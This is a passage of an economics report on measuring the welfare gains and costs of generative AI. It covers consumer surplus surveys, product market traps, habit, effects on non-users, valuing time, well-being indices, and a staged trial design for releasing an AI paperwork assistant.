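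Some students may also have wanted to switch off TikTok because they dislike technology companies or seeing other people on their phones. To check, the researchers asked the same questions about map apps, where non-users are unlikely to feel left out. The average user still wanted maps to exist, but put a different value on switching them off for everyone than on giving them up while others kept them. Part of the $79 is therefore probably unrelated to feeling left out.

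The Stanford surveys of generative AI asked only the first question, the price for leaving alone.

### What parents would pay for a teenager's AI

In *Social dynamics of AI adoption in parents’ educational decisions*, Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar trap in schoolwork. They asked American parents of 13- to 18-year-olds how much they would pay for three months of a premium AI subscription, worth $60, for their teenager to use without restrictions. Each parent answered four times, once each for a state where 20, 40, 60 or 80 per cent of other teenagers used AI. One parent in a hundred then received either the subscription or a sum of money, depending on their answer for the scenario closest to reality.

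Parents' willingness to pay rose by $1.83 for every ten-percentage-point increase in the share of other teenagers using AI. The fitted line rises from about $17 when a fifth of teenagers use AI to about $28 when four-fifths do, an increase of more than 60 per cent. Parents who see four scenarios in a row may feel they should give different answers. In a smaller test, 186 parents saw only one scenario each, and the averages were $17.98 and $26.02, a rise of 45 per cent.

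The researchers told every parent that AI improves writing while students are using it. They also told a random half about a field experiment in which high school students with access to AI later scored nearly 20 per cent lower on quantitative reasoning without it. This warning changed what parents believed about AI and skills, but not what they would pay. It raised the share who would prefer that no student could use AI from 44 to 57 per cent.

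Warnings reduced demand more in other versions of the experiment. *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption* (Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues, 2025, working-paper version) estimates the warning's first effect on willingness to pay at −$0.36, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −$2.55 to +$1.83. When the researchers reran the experiment without mentioning any benefits, the same warning cut willingness to pay by $4.22, or 19 per cent, and made parents about a third less sensitive to what other teenagers did. A stronger warning in a later experiment also reduced demand. Information can therefore affect demand, but in every version parents offered more when more of the other teenagers had AI.

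Parents might pay more for a popular product because they take its popularity as a sign of quality. If so, hearing that more teenagers use AI should make parents rate it more highly and support a ban less. Bursztyn and colleagues told 674 parents that either 40 or 80 per cent of teenagers in their state used AI, and found no significant change in parents' ratings or their support for a ban. The test was weaker than the gap between those figures suggests, because the message moved parents' own estimates of teenage use by only 15 percentage points.

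The experiment suggests a trap but doesn't measure one the way the TikTok study did. The researchers didn't ask parents what they would pay to keep AI from every student, and parents could support a ban in the survey without giving anything up. Of the 993 parents, 458 said they would prefer that no student used AI but that their own teenager used it at least occasionally. When asked why, about a fifth of these 458 mentioned keeping up with others. Others said they allowed it only outside schoolwork, limited it, or couldn't control it. By their own explanations, about 9 per cent of all the parents were clearly in a trap. The researchers regard that as a lower bound, since people often leave out reasons in written answers.

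### Schoolwork, job applications and tax forms

Social media and AI can both make life harder for people who abstain, but for different reasons. Students stay on TikTok partly because their friends are there, whereas students who give up chatbots may fall in a ranking. Where teachers grade on a curve or universities offer a fixed number of places, one student's better essay lowers another's rank, and job applicants compete in the same way. An interviewee told Kapoor of the University of California, Berkeley, that students need near-perfect grades to win internships and graduate places, and AI can produce an assignment in under 30 minutes.

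Part of this pressure may come from a mistaken belief about what other students do. In the University of Michigan's *Results of the Fall 2025 U-M Undergraduate Student GenAI Sentiment Survey*, 80 per cent of respondents thought that their peers followed the rules on AI only sometimes, rarely or never. Students may be overestimating how many of their peers cheat, much as they overestimate how much others drink, or they may be understating their own cheating. If they are overestimating, publishing accurate figures would relieve some of the pressure, but it wouldn't help in a race where the others really are ahead.

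None of this applies when Carol uses an assistant for her tax form, because her refund doesn't depend on whether her neighbours have AI too. If she goes without AI, she is no worse off because they have it. The product's existence is therefore worth nothing to a non-user, and the price she asks for giving it up equals what she gains from its existence. The same goes for a recipe, a repair or an explanation of a blood test.

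Many uses fall between the two. When a student asks a chatbot to explain photosynthesis, she may gain an advantage over a classmate in grades, but she also learns about photosynthesis, which does the classmate no harm. The design of a tool affects the balance. Of 202 parents, 56 per cent supported banning an app that solves maths problems, but only 39 per cent supported banning a structured tutor. The parents were willing to pay more for either tool as more teenagers used it.

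Researchers could find out where AI is a trap by asking all three TikTok questions separately about homework, job applications, household paperwork and companionship. For paperwork, the three prices should be about the same.

### Habit and regret

A trap can catch people with perfect self-control, so habit is a separate reason to doubt the price a user asks. Suppose a man would want $100 to give up his companion chatbot for a month, $60 for the conversations he would miss and $40 for two restless weeks while he adjusts. After that, he would ask for only $60 a month. Multiplying his first answer by twelve to get an annual value would count the $40 every month, though he would go through the adjustment only once.

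Habit doesn't always make a valuation too high. Someone who has spent a year learning to use an assistant well will ask for more money to give it up, and the extra value is real. But the amount can also rise because a user has lost a skill. A student who can no longer write an essay unaided would want a large sum to do without AI, and part of that sum would measure the harm from losing that ability.

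In *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) used an experiment to separate habit from weak self-control. In 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults who agreed to install an app that tracked their phone use. They paid participants in a random group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their social media use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39 per cent. Six weeks after the payments stopped, the group still used social media 12 minutes a day less than the others, which is a sign of habit.

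To test self-control, the researchers let another random group set optional daily limits on their own apps. 89 per cent did, and their use fell by 22 minutes a day. On average, they would pay $4.20 to keep the limits for three weeks. People who always did as they planned would have no reason to pay for limits.

Allcott and colleagues put both results into a model of how people choose and estimated that self-control problems, made worse by habit, account for 31 per cent of social media use, or 48 minutes a day. People would have avoided this use if they could have stuck to their plans. The amount is under 10 minutes a day for 22 per cent of participants and over 100 minutes for 13 per cent. The researchers guided people through setting their limits, so a limit that people had to find in a settings menu would reduce use much less.

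In the model, overuse costs each person $4.62 over three weeks, or about 28 cents per hour of overuse. The loss is small because people still get something out of those hours, just slightly less than they would have got from what they had planned to do. Over a month the loss comes to about $6.60, while the median Facebook user in the Stanford study with Meta wanted $31 to give up that one site. Overuse therefore reduces the value of social media but leaves most of it.

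The correction to a survey valuation may be smaller still. People who know they will overuse an app next month already allow for this when they name their price for giving it up, because giving it up would also stop the overuse. Their price is too high only to the extent that they fail to foresee the problem, and participants in the experiment partly foresaw it, though they underestimated their future use. However, the model leaves out any effect of one person's use on another's. If overuse by some people draws in their friends, the two problems make each other worse.

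No one seems to have run a comparable experiment on AI, and existing studies don't measure what share of its use people regret. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 334 Reddit entries about compulsive chatbot use and sorted them into role-play, companionship and endless questioning. In *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025), teenagers describe neglecting schoolwork and friends for Character.AI. People who write such posts have usually decided that they have a problem, so counting them doesn't show how many other users regret their use. Existing questionnaires don't solve this, because *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) found that scales of AI dependence did not match young adults' own accounts of whether they were dependent.

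An experiment on AI could copy the one on social media by offering ChatGPT users a limit they could set themselves, then asking what they would pay to keep it. Minutes alone would be a poor measure, so the limit would also have to cover kinds of request, such as "don't write my code for me before ten o'clock". In *Stuck in a Spiral* (2026), computing students compared their use of AI to an addiction because they kept turning to it against their own judgement of what would help them learn. A student can do that in two minutes, and may regret it more than an hour of idle chat.

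### Costs and gains for people who don't use AI

A survey of users leaves out everyone else, and any harms to users that don't depend on their own use. If Carol gave up her assistant, her electricity bill would stay the same and criminals could still clone her sister's voice.

Bharwani, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI for American Households*, written for the campaign group Groundwork Collaborative, cite an estimate that online scams and cybercrime cost Americans $148 billion in 2025. This isn't comparable with the Stanford survey's estimate that generative AI is worth $172 billion a year, because it includes every kind of online fraud, most kinds of which existed before chatbots, and allows for a large number of unreported crimes. If AI were responsible for a tenth of the $148 billion, the cost would be about $15 billion, or 9 per cent of the Stanford total. The comparison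 depends on AI's true share, which is unknown.

Bharwani and colleagues also blame data centres for higher energy bills. The United States has roughly 130 million households, so each extra dollar on the monthly bill costs them about $1.6 billion a year in total. Some of that money becomes profit for power companies, so it is a loss to households but not to the country as a whole.

Losses to displaced workers need similar care. The $200 that a tax preparer loses to a chatbot is also $200 that the customer saves, and the price she would ask to give up AI already includes that saving. If the preparer soon finds other work that pays as well, nothing more needs subtracting. If he spends three months out of work when he would have earned $4,000 a month, he loses $12,000, which a survey of users would miss. That loss equals the annual surplus of about eight users at the Stanford mean of $124.50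 a month.

People's use of AI may also damage the AI models they share. *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (Baumann and Akçay, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which each person gains by handing tasks to AI, but AI-written text then fills the data used to train later AI models and makes them worse. The result is theoretical, and developers have so far kept improving their models despite the growing amount of AI text online.

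The gains that surveys miss could be just as large. If AI lets a tax preparer charge $150 instead of $200, even customers who have never opened a chatbot save $50 each. A user who gave up AI for a month would keep that saving, so she wouldn't include it in the payment she'd ask for. People who never use AI would also gain from a medicine it helped discover.

To measure such effects, which distort an ordinary trial, researchers need to vary how many people around someone use AI. Suppose 20 schools, chosen at random, gave an AI tutor to a fifth of their pupils and another 20 gave it to four-fifths. Comparing pupils without the tutor in the two sets of schools would show how other pupils' use affects them. The test would need a fixed standard, because a pupil can rise in a class ranking only if another falls. Job centres could likewise vary the share of job seekers in each town who get AI help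 with applications, and count how many people there found work.

### Taking users at their word

Economists who value consumer surplus because it lets people judge for themselves would object to second-guessing the answers. A user who refuses $100 to go without AI has taken into account her deadlines, her children and how much patience she has for filling in forms. Experts have often been wrong about what is good for other people, so anyone who wants to set her answer aside should have evidence, not just worries about AI.

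This is a good argument against much of the case for restricting AI. The parents who favoured a ban, for example, may have been wrong about learning. Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, gave some of 334 university students an AI tutor while they prepared for an exam. Access raised their scores by 0.23 standard deviations, and students with unrestricted access did better than those who had to read on their own first. The study covered a single exam, so it can't show whether students lose skills over a year. But a ban based on the parents' fears could have lowered these students' marks.

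The argument is much weaker against the TikTok results, because those came from users. The students who used TikTok first asked for money to leave it, and 60 per cent of them then said, in answer to another question, that they would pay to be rid of it. The people who set limits on their own phones were also acting on their own judgement. If users are the best judges, researchers should ask them both about giving up a product alone and about everybody giving it up.

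A ban may not make everyone stop, even if people want everyone to stop. A May 2026 research brief from the Becker Friedman Institute reported that only about one in four Australians aged 14 and 15 had complied with the country's ban on social media for their age group. About two-thirds would have to comply before young teenagers thought it worth joining them. If most people carry on, those who obey a ban are in the worst position in the TikTok table, off the platform while everyone else is on it.

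Users also can't be expected to know how their use affects strangers. Carol is the best judge of whether her assistant is worth having, but she can't know whether it has raised a neighbour's electricity bill or put a tax preparer out of work. Evidence of those effects has to come from bills, crime reports and employment records.

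## Combining the accounts without counting a gain twice

Gains measured in hours, dollars and mood points can overlap, so adding them up can count the same benefit twice. Suppose Carol, the hospital receptionist whose assistant saves her half an hour of paperwork a week, would want $60 to go without it for a month. That $60 of consumer surplus already includes the time she saves, worth $43 at her wage, and her better mood, because those are the reasons she asks for $60. If the time accounts for $43 of it, her dislike of forms accounts for the other $17, and the assistant is worth $60 to her in total. Similarly, if she spends the saved half hour at work and takes home $10 more a week, that time can't also count as leisure.

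*A Note on the Value of Free Services* (2019) sets out the idea that households themselves produce the value of free services, which leads to the same conclusion. Carol's assistant cuts the cost of producing finished paperwork, and her surplus already includes that saving.

An analyst can safely add only the effects Carol left out when she named her price. These include effects on other people, such as a tax preparer's lost income, and effects on herself that she didn't foresee. HM Treasury, the British finance ministry, notes in its *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021) that valuations based on people's choices assume that people are well informed and correctly predict their own satisfaction. If Carol's assistant is making her lonelier and she hasn't noticed, the analyst should count the loneliness as a separate loss. If she has noticed, she has already lowered her price to account for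 it. No survey so far distinguishes between these two cases.

### Turning hours into dollars

An hour of household work is usually priced at either its replacement cost, which is what a hired worker would charge to do it, or its opportunity cost, which is what the person could have earned in that time. Carol's opportunity cost is $20.

Replacement cost assumes that a hired worker would do the job as quickly and as well as the person at home. It suits chores that people often pay for, and there are now more of these. Coyle and colleagues report that eight kinds of paid work that can replace household tasks, including childcare and food services, grew from about 11 per cent of American payroll jobs in 1990 to 15.7 per cent in 2025.

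Valuing Carol's time at its opportunity cost assumes she could have worked another half hour at her usual wage and would have minded it no more than the paperwork. If deductions take a quarter of her pay, she gives up only $15 an hour. The method gives no obvious price for a retired person's time, and it values an hour saved for a surgeon as much as several hours saved for a cleaner. Carol could also pay a bookkeeper to do her forms, so if she does them herself, the time is probably worth no more to her than the bookkeeper's fee plus the bother of hiring one.

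The US Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles American GDP, also publishes a separate account of household production. Bridgman (2026), in *Introducing Expanded Indicators in the U.S. Household Production Economic Statistics*, puts it at 16 per cent of a GDP that includes it, and 30 per cent of a similarly extended measure of consumption, in 2024. The account values what households produce by what goes into it:

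value added by households = payments for the use of durable goods + hourly wage × hours

This formula makes the account a poor guide to time saved by AI. At $12.02 an hour, Carol's two hours of paperwork count as $24.04 of production a week. When the assistant cuts the work to an hour and a half, it counts as $18.03, although she completes the same forms. Over a year, the account shows a loss of $313. It leaves out the extra time she spends in the garden with her friend because that is leisure, although it would count any gardening she did. Pricing the finished forms instead of the hours would remove the false loss, but statistical offices rarely have the data to do this.

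### The $100 billion half hour

Iscenko and colleagues suggest that if AI saved Americans an average of half an hour a week at home, the gain could be worth about $100 billion a year. In their detailed estimates, they assume that AI saves 0.5, 2 or 5 per cent of the 17.8 hours a week that the average American spends on household work. At $12.02 an hour, a saving of 0.5 per cent is worth $56 per person a year and $14.9 billion in total, so they must be counting about 266 million adults. A saving of 5 per cent is worth $149 billion a year.

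On the same basis, half an hour a week is 26 hours a year, worth $313 per adult and $83 billion in total. A total of $100 billion would require an hourly value of about $14.50. Inflation probably explains the gap, since the $12.02 figure is about five years old and the team chose not to update it. They also note that replacing legal and tax help would cost more than $12.02 an hour.

A bigger question is who saves the half hour. If 56 per cent of adults use AI, as assumed earlier, there are about 149 million users.

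| Value of an hour | Every adult saves half an hour | Only AI users save half an hour |
|---|---|---|
| $12.02 (replacement cost) | $83 billion | $47 billion |
| $14.46 (the rate that gives $100 billion) | $100 billion | $56 billion |
| $20 (Carol's wage) | $138 billion | $77 billion |

If the half hour is instead an average that includes people who save nothing, each user would have to save about 54 minutes a week. That is 5 per cent of household work, the top of the range the team considered.

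None of these savings has been measured. Iscenko and colleagues say that no causal data exist on how much time AI saves at home. They cite an estimate that AI cuts the time for some online household tasks by 43 to 64 per cent, but that estimate comes from the browsing records discussed earlier, whose implied gains are too large to believe. They also note that their totals are not far out of line with the Stanford estimate of $172 billion in consumer surplus, but this is weak support because the totals range from $14.9 billion to $149 billion. The Stanford figure also covers AI use at work and for fun, and it already includes the value of time saved at home, so adding the $100 billion to it would count that time twice.

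### One number for a whole country

Economists who want a single measure need a common unit and a rule for weighing one benefit against another. Jones and Klenow (2010), in *Beyond GDP?*, use consumption as the unit and take the rule from the standard theory of choice under uncertainty. They imagine a person who will live in some country without knowing whether he will be rich or poor, overworked or idle, or will die young. They then define λ as the share of American consumption that would make life in the United States as attractive to him as life in, say, France.

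In 2005 French GDP per person was 67 per cent of the American figure, and French consumption was 60 per cent. But the French lived longer, worked less and had less inequality, so λ for France is 92 per cent.

The same method can compare a country with AI to the same country without it. In the simplest version,

log λ = (Δ*e*/*e*) × *u* + Δ log *c* + Δ*v*(*ℓ*) − ½ Δσ²

Here Δ means the value with AI minus the value without it. Life expectancy is *e*, and *u* is how much a year of life is worth to the average person, in the model's units. Average consumption is *c*, and σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm of consumption, a measure of inequality. Leisure, *ℓ*, is the share of 5,840 waking hours a year that a person does not spend on paid work, and *v* is the value of that leisure. With Jones and Klenow's preferred parameters, *v* = −7.1 × (1 − *ℓ*)², so the harm from work grows more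 than in proportion to the hours worked.

Suppose that after some years AI has changed four things, starting from the American figures in the paper.

| Change due to AI | Calculation | Effect, as a percentage of consumption |
|---|---|---|
| Consumption rises by 2 per cent | log 1.02 | +1.98 |
| Paid work falls by half an hour a week per person, from 877 to 851 hours a year | 7.1 × [(877/5,840)² − (851/5,840)²] | +0.94 |
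| Life expectancy rises by a tenth of a year, from 77.4 | (0.1/77.4) × 4.7 | +0.61 |
| Inequality widens, with σ rising from 0.538 to 0.550 | −½ × (0.550² − 0.538²) | −0.65 |
| Total | | +2.9 |

People would be as well off as if they had 2.9 per cent more to consume and nothing else had changed. Five weeks of extra life count for almost a third as much as the rise in consumption, because Jones and Klenow base the value of a year of life on studies of what people pay to avoid fatal risks, and set it so that a 40-year-old's remaining life is worth $6 million.

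The measure has a serious gap for AI used at home, because it counts all waking time outside paid work as leisure, including household production. Moving Carol's half hour from paperwork to the garden therefore leaves λ unchanged. The measure also counts the time people gain by losing their jobs as leisure. When someone who worked 1,800 hours a year becomes unemployed, the value of their leisure rises by 7.1 × (1,800/5,840)², or 0.67, which is enough to offset a 49 per cent fall in consumption. The formula applies the same preferences to everybody, including people who wanted to keep their jobs. Jones and Klenow (2016), in *Appendix for “Beyond GDP?”*, also acknowledge that the measure is not good at capturing transitions, because it treats leisure and death rates at each age as fixed. The spread of AI would be such a transition.

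### Pricing a point of life satisfaction

The British government has gone furthest with another approach, which starts from how people rate their lives. A WELLBY, or well-being-adjusted life year, is a one-point change in one person's life satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 10, for one year. HM Treasury values it at £13,000 in 2019 prices, with a range from £10,000 to £16,000. If a randomised trial found that a programme raised satisfaction by 0.2 points, the benefit would be £2,600 per person for each year the increase lasted. According to the *Wellbeing guidance for appraisal background paper reviewing methods and approaches*, the lower end comes from the value that officials already put on a year of good health, and the upper end from estimates of what people would pay for more life satisfaction.

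Unlike the other measures, the WELLBY captures the harm of unemployment well. People out of work rate their lives 0.46 points lower, a loss valued at £5,980 a year. The studies hold income constant, so an analyst can add this loss to the lost wages without double counting. The loss lasts because people do not get used to being unemployed.

The method has well-known weaknesses, and the guidance lists most of them. Like an average of mood ratings, it assumes that every step on the scale is equal and that a point means the same to everyone. The monetary value of a point also depends heavily on how much income affects satisfaction. With HM Treasury's estimate of that effect and a net income of £25,000, a point is worth about £12,800. If income mattered half as much, that value would double. Other valuation methods can give quite different results. For a home flooded with sewage, the WELLBY method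 gives £145,220, while a survey of what customers would pay to avoid it gives £101,500.

Small gains are even harder to detect. The average user in the Stanford survey of March 2026 valued AI at about $1,500 a year, equivalent to less than a tenth of a point of life satisfaction. If ratings have a standard deviation of two points, a trial would need about 9,800 people in each group to detect a change of 0.08 points. Mood ratings might be more sensitive, but HM Treasury has no standard way of converting them into money.

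Chaining estimates together avoids this problem but produces numbers that nobody has tested. The guidance values a move from being "occasionally" to "hardly ever" lonely at £9,100 a year, while warning that the causality is unclear. If that step is about one standard deviation, the fall in loneliness that Zhao and colleagues found when people gave up AI for two weeks would be worth £900 a year. But the same trial found no significant change in broader psychological well-being, which is much closer to what a WELLBY is meant to measure.

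### Who gets the gain

A national total does not show how evenly the surplus is distributed. On the curve fitted earlier to the March 2026 survey, 24 per cent of users would refuse $200 to go a month without AI, and they account for about 87 per cent of the total surplus.

Economists often adjust totals for income, because an extra $100 matters more to a poor household. The UK government's *Green Book* (2026), its manual for assessing public spending, multiplies each group's gain by

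weight = (national median income ÷ the group's median income)^1.3

Weighted by income, a gain of $100 counts as $246 for a household on half the median income and $41 for one on twice the median. Suppose AI is worth $10,000 in total to 100 people, 50 on half the median income and 50 on twice the median. If each person gains $100, the weighted total is about $14,300. If the richer 50 gain $200 each and the others gain nothing, it is about $4,100.

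These weights depend only on income. The weighted total would be $10,000 whether ten heavy users on the median income got the whole $10,000 or 100 people on that income shared it. Because income was only weakly related to valuations in the Stanford survey, income weights would do little to show how concentrated the value of AI is. Reporting the share that goes to the top tenth of users would show this directly.

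Income weights should apply to gains in income but not to WELLBYs, which already count a point the same for rich and poor. Weighting WELLBYs by income would correct for income differences twice. In a worked example, HM Treasury's guidance multiplies the extra income of a young person who finds a minimum-wage job by 2.4, then adds the £5,980 for well-being without weighting it.

Income weights also miss differences between men and women. Women do more household work, so they stand to save more time, but Iscenko and colleagues note that this advantage could shrink or even reverse if women keep using AI less than men do.

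### A saved half hour and a lost job

We can compare Carol's half hour over a year with a harmful case from earlier, in which her son loses his job to an AI system at 45 and spends a year looking for another. We assume he worked 1,800 hours a year for $20 an hour.

| Account | Carol's half hour, for a year | Her son's year out of work |
|---|---|---|
| GDP | No change | Little change if the AI system does his work |
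| Household production, valued by hours | Falls by $313 | Rises, because he does more housework |
| Leisure in time diaries | Up 26 hours | Up about 1,250 hours |
| Consumer surplus from AI | Up $520, or more if she dislikes forms | Not recorded, and his own price for AI may rise if he needs it for job applications |
| Average mood, 0 to 10 | Up 0.01 to 0.03 points, too little to detect | Unclear, since he escapes work but may enjoy the rest of his day less |
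| Life satisfaction | Too little to detect | Down 0.46 points, worth £5,980 |
| Consumption-equivalent index (λ) | No change | A gain unless his consumption falls by about half |

No account is reliable in both columns. Time diaries and consumer surplus both measure Carol's gain, but diaries count her son's unemployment as a much larger gain, and consumer surplus leaves it out. Life satisfaction reflects his loss but is too coarse to detect her half-hour gain. Lifetime leisure, like the diaries, counts his unemployment as a gain.

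His lost pay of $36,000, like the tax preparer's $200, cancels out in an unweighted total if the AI system costs little to run, because his employer or its customers save about as much. The fall in his life satisfaction does not cancel, because nobody else gains it. With income weights, his lost pay would count for more than the savings, since he is probably poorer now than the people who keep them.

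### An index or a dashboard

The makers of a single index must state how much an hour of leisure is worth in consumption, or a year of life in dollars. Readers can then dispute those values, and a government can't pick whichever indicator is rising. But the weights may be arbitrary. The United Nations' Human Development Index, for example, puts income, life expectancy and education on scales from 0 to 1 and averages them. Jones and Klenow, who cite the economist Martin Ravallion's criticism of such "mashup indices", derive their own weights from a theory of what people want, but under that theory Carol's son still counts as better off than he was at work.

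A dashboard avoids that mistake by showing his extra leisure next to his lower life satisfaction, but it can lead to another. If hours saved, consumer surplus and mood all rise, readers may count one gain three times. A good dashboard would therefore mark which rows overlap and give a short list of those that don't, such as users' surplus, effects on people who don't use the product, and the well-being of those who lose work. It would show the surplus at more than one cap and how it is split between heavy and light users. Product market traps need their own row, because users' surplus can be large even when users wish the product did not exist.

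The UK government takes a similar approach in its own decisions. Its manual says that a single summary figure is not enough to judge value for money, and that officials should not reject a proposal just because its ratio of benefits to costs falls below a threshold. It recommends a summary table covering benefits measured in money, benefits that have no price, risks, the cost to public finances, and who gains or loses.

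It also calls for switching values, which show how far an assumption would have to move to change the decision. At $1.30 to the pound, and ignoring inflation since 2019, the £5,980 well-being loss from a year of unemployment is about $7,800. That equals the value of a year of saved half hours for 15 people like Carol. If an AI system saved 1,000 people like her that much time on paperwork but put 67 people out of work for a year, the well-being loss alone would cancel the gain.

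## Using the measures to decide whether and how to deploy AI

Knowing that 67 lost jobs would cancel the time saved is useful only to someone who can still change the rollout, such as a developer about to release a feature, an employer or school adopting a tool, or a government deciding whether to approve or restrict one. Each can collect only some of the measures.

### Who decides, and what they can measure

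A developer can switch on a feature for a random half of its users and see how they use it that same day. It can also use the app to ask them about their mood, or offer them money to give the feature up. But its logs stop when the user closes the app. To find out whether Carol, the hospital receptionist, spent the half hour she saved in the garden or on more forms, the developer would have to ask her to keep a diary.

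An employer has records of pay, hours and output, and can choose which department gets an AI system first. Staff may not want their manager to know that they now finish their work by three o'clock, so they will fill in time diaries more honestly if an outside researcher collects them and reports only averages. A school has marks, but it also needs tests without AI, because marks for work done with AI don't show what pupils can do alone. Only governments can easily follow people who don't use an AI product, through employment records, crime reports and time-use surveys. A government thinking of banning AI from homework could also ask parents and pupils the three questions from the TikTok study.

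The UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* tells officials who use AI in public services to consider a randomised trial first, because it is easier to control who gets a digital service than who gets a new road. Officials can randomise who gets access, when they get it, or who is encouraged to use it. They can randomise encouragement even when the service has to be open to everyone. Suppose a council offers all residents a paperwork assistant and sends reminders to a random half. If the reminders raise the share using it from 30 to 50 per cent, and average paperwork time is 4 minutes a week lower in the reminded half, each extra user saves about 20 minutes a week (4 ÷ 0.2).

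### Three stages of a release

Suppose a company has built an assistant that fills in forms, pays bills and follows up on insurance claims. The company expects the assistant to save half an hour a week for people like Carol, who spend about two hours a week on paperwork. The half hour, the costs and the spread of paperwork times used below are assumptions.

The company first needs a minimum worthwhile effect, the smallest gain that would justify the release:

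minimum worthwhile saving = cost per user ÷ value of an hour

If running the assistant and correcting its mistakes costs $13 a month per user, and an hour saved is worth $12.02, the assistant has to save each user at least 65 minutes a month, or 15 minutes a week, to cover its cost. The trial's minimum detectable effect must be no larger than that.

Forecasts tend to be too hopeful. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026) requires officials to cut expected benefits in line with their organisation's past forecasting errors. If the company's earlier features delivered 60 per cent of what it had predicted, it should expect 18 minutes instead of 30, which is only a little above the minimum.

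Before release, the company writes down the expected gain, the people it is for, one main measure and one measure that could reveal harm. Here the main measure is weekly minutes spent on paperwork, including time spent checking the assistant's work, and the harm measure is loneliness. Choosing in advance matters because a company that tracks twenty outcomes will, on average, find one that looks statistically significant by chance. The British government's revised evaluation handbook, the Magenta Book, recommends registering such plans publicly, according to Civil Service World's *Treasury publishes ‘significantly revised’ Magenta Book*. The company can choose the harm measure by holding a pre-mortem, the UK guidance's term for an exercise in which people imagine that the project has failed and suggest why.

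| Stage | Duration | Minimum worthwhile effect | Result that would stop or change the rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before release: 100 volunteers do two similar batches of forms, one with the assistant and one without | 4 weeks | 15 minutes saved on two hours of forms | A smaller saving, or more serious mistakes with the assistant than without it |
| During release: 4,000 people join a waiting list, and a random half wait | 12 weeks | 15 minutes saved a week | A smaller saving, or a rise in loneliness of 0.05 standard deviations that the trial can't rule out |
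| After release: a random 5 per cent of new users go without the assistant, and a choice experiment takes place twice a year | 1 year, then repeated | 15 minutes saved a week, and an average asking price of $13 a month | Either figure falls below its minimum, or the price rises while the time saved does not |

In the first stage, each volunteer serves as their own comparison. If the time saved varies between people with a standard deviation of 60 minutes, 100 volunteers are enough to detect an average saving of about 17 minutes. This stage can rule out a useless product, but it can't show what people do with the assistant at home.

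The waiting list in the second stage keeps the comparison fair, because everyone on it wanted the assistant. People are also more likely to keep filling in diaries if they know they will get access in twelve weeks. They fill in diaries on all seven days of the final week, since a single day would miss most people's paperwork. Average mood over the whole day will barely change, so prompts at random moments are better used to find out how people feel while doing paperwork. Over two weeks, the prompts will reach each person during paperwork only once or twice, but 1,600 people would give about 2,400 ratings.

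In the third stage, the company offers people money to give up the assistant, with the same offers and the same cap each time. A rise in the amount people require is normally a good sign, but if the time saved has not also risen, users may have forgotten how to do the forms themselves or come to rely on records that only the assistant holds. The company could check by asking some users to go without the assistant for two weeks and timing them on a standard form. Anyone in the comparison group who needs the assistant should be able to opt out, and an ethics committee should review the plan.

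### The trial in numbers

If weekly paperwork time varies between people with a standard deviation of 100 minutes, detecting a saving of 15 minutes takes 2 × (2.8 × 100 / 15)², or about 700 people in each group. The company sets its limit for the loneliness check at 0.05 standard deviations, half the effect that Zhao and colleagues found, because a single feature should matter less than all AI assistants together. Detecting an effect that small takes more people, about 4,000 in total, which leaves 1,600 in each group if a fifth drop out, as happened in their trial.

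The company will release the assistant if the estimated saving is at least 15 minutes and the whole 95 per cent confidence interval for loneliness is below a rise of 0.05. The second condition is stricter than requiring no statistically significant rise in loneliness, because a small trial could meet that requirement by being too imprecise to detect a rise.

| Possible result | Minutes saved a week (95% interval) | Rise in loneliness, in standard deviations (95% interval) | Decision |
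|---|---|---|---|
| Clear gain | 27 (20 to 34) | 0.01 (−0.025 to 0.045) | Release, keeping a comparison group |
| Small gain | 9 (2 to 16) | 0.00 (−0.035 to 0.035) | Hold back, and check whether users are completing more forms |
| Gain with harm | 27 (20 to 34) | 0.06 (0.025 to 0.095) | Pause, redesign and test again |

In the second case, the saving is real but worth only about $8 a month, less than the $13 cost. The company should still check what people did with the assistant. If they filed insurance appeals that they would otherwise have dropped, the diary understates their gain. Offering them real money to give up the assistant would show whether they value it at more than $13.

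It could also release the assistant only to people who save the most time, but the trial may be too small to identify them. If retired people make up a tenth of the sample, there will be 160 in each arm of the trial, so the trial could detect only a saving of 31 minutes or more among them. For such cases, the UK guidance recommends recruiting extra people from small groups that matter and weighting the results afterwards.

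The third case is the hardest. The company could publish the result and let users decide, but users would notice the time they saved every week and might never connect the assistant with seeing less of a sister who used to help with the forms. A redesigned assistant might suggest that users ask someone they know when a question calls for it. The company could also track time spent with other people as an early warning of loneliness. In an exploratory analysis, Zhao and colleagues found that changes in socialising after one week partly accounted for the later fall in loneliness, though something else could have caused both.

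These rules will sometimes reject a good product. A harmless assistant that truly saves 18 minutes would pass each test about four times in five, so it would fail at least one about a third of the time. If the company required the whole interval for time saved to lie above 15 minutes, the assistant would pass that test only about one time in eight. A larger trial would reduce these errors but cost more.

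### What official appraisal accepts

A government that ran this trial could easily put a price on the minutes, because British officials already value time saved on journeys when they assess transport projects. HM Treasury ranks surveys about hypothetical offers below evidence from what people actually do, and warns that the answers are often biased or inconsistent. Officials should use these surveys only when there is no robust evidence from actual behaviour. Under that rule, the Stanford surveys of generative AI are a fallback. Paying some people to give up a service comes closer to the evidence HM Treasury prefers.

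HM Treasury also accepts estimates based on life satisfaction, and says that market prices can mislead when a product is worse for people's well-being than they realise. That could justify counting an effect on loneliness that users had not noticed. Officials normally have to assume that people who leave other jobs will fill any jobs a project creates, so a government needs strong evidence to justify an AI scheme by the jobs it creates. If the scheme makes people redundant, officials should assess the wider social effects.

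American agencies weigh the costs and benefits of regulations under Circular A-4, guidance from the White House's Office of Management and Budget. *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship* (Cordes, 2026) recounts that the office finished a major revision in 2023, which lasted only until January 2025. The economist Kenkel notes that a new administration restored the 2003 version. He expects economists to keep arguing about whether to judge a rule by its total gains or also by who receives them. That choice matters for AI if a few heavy users get most of the benefit.

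### LifeVal: choosing what to build

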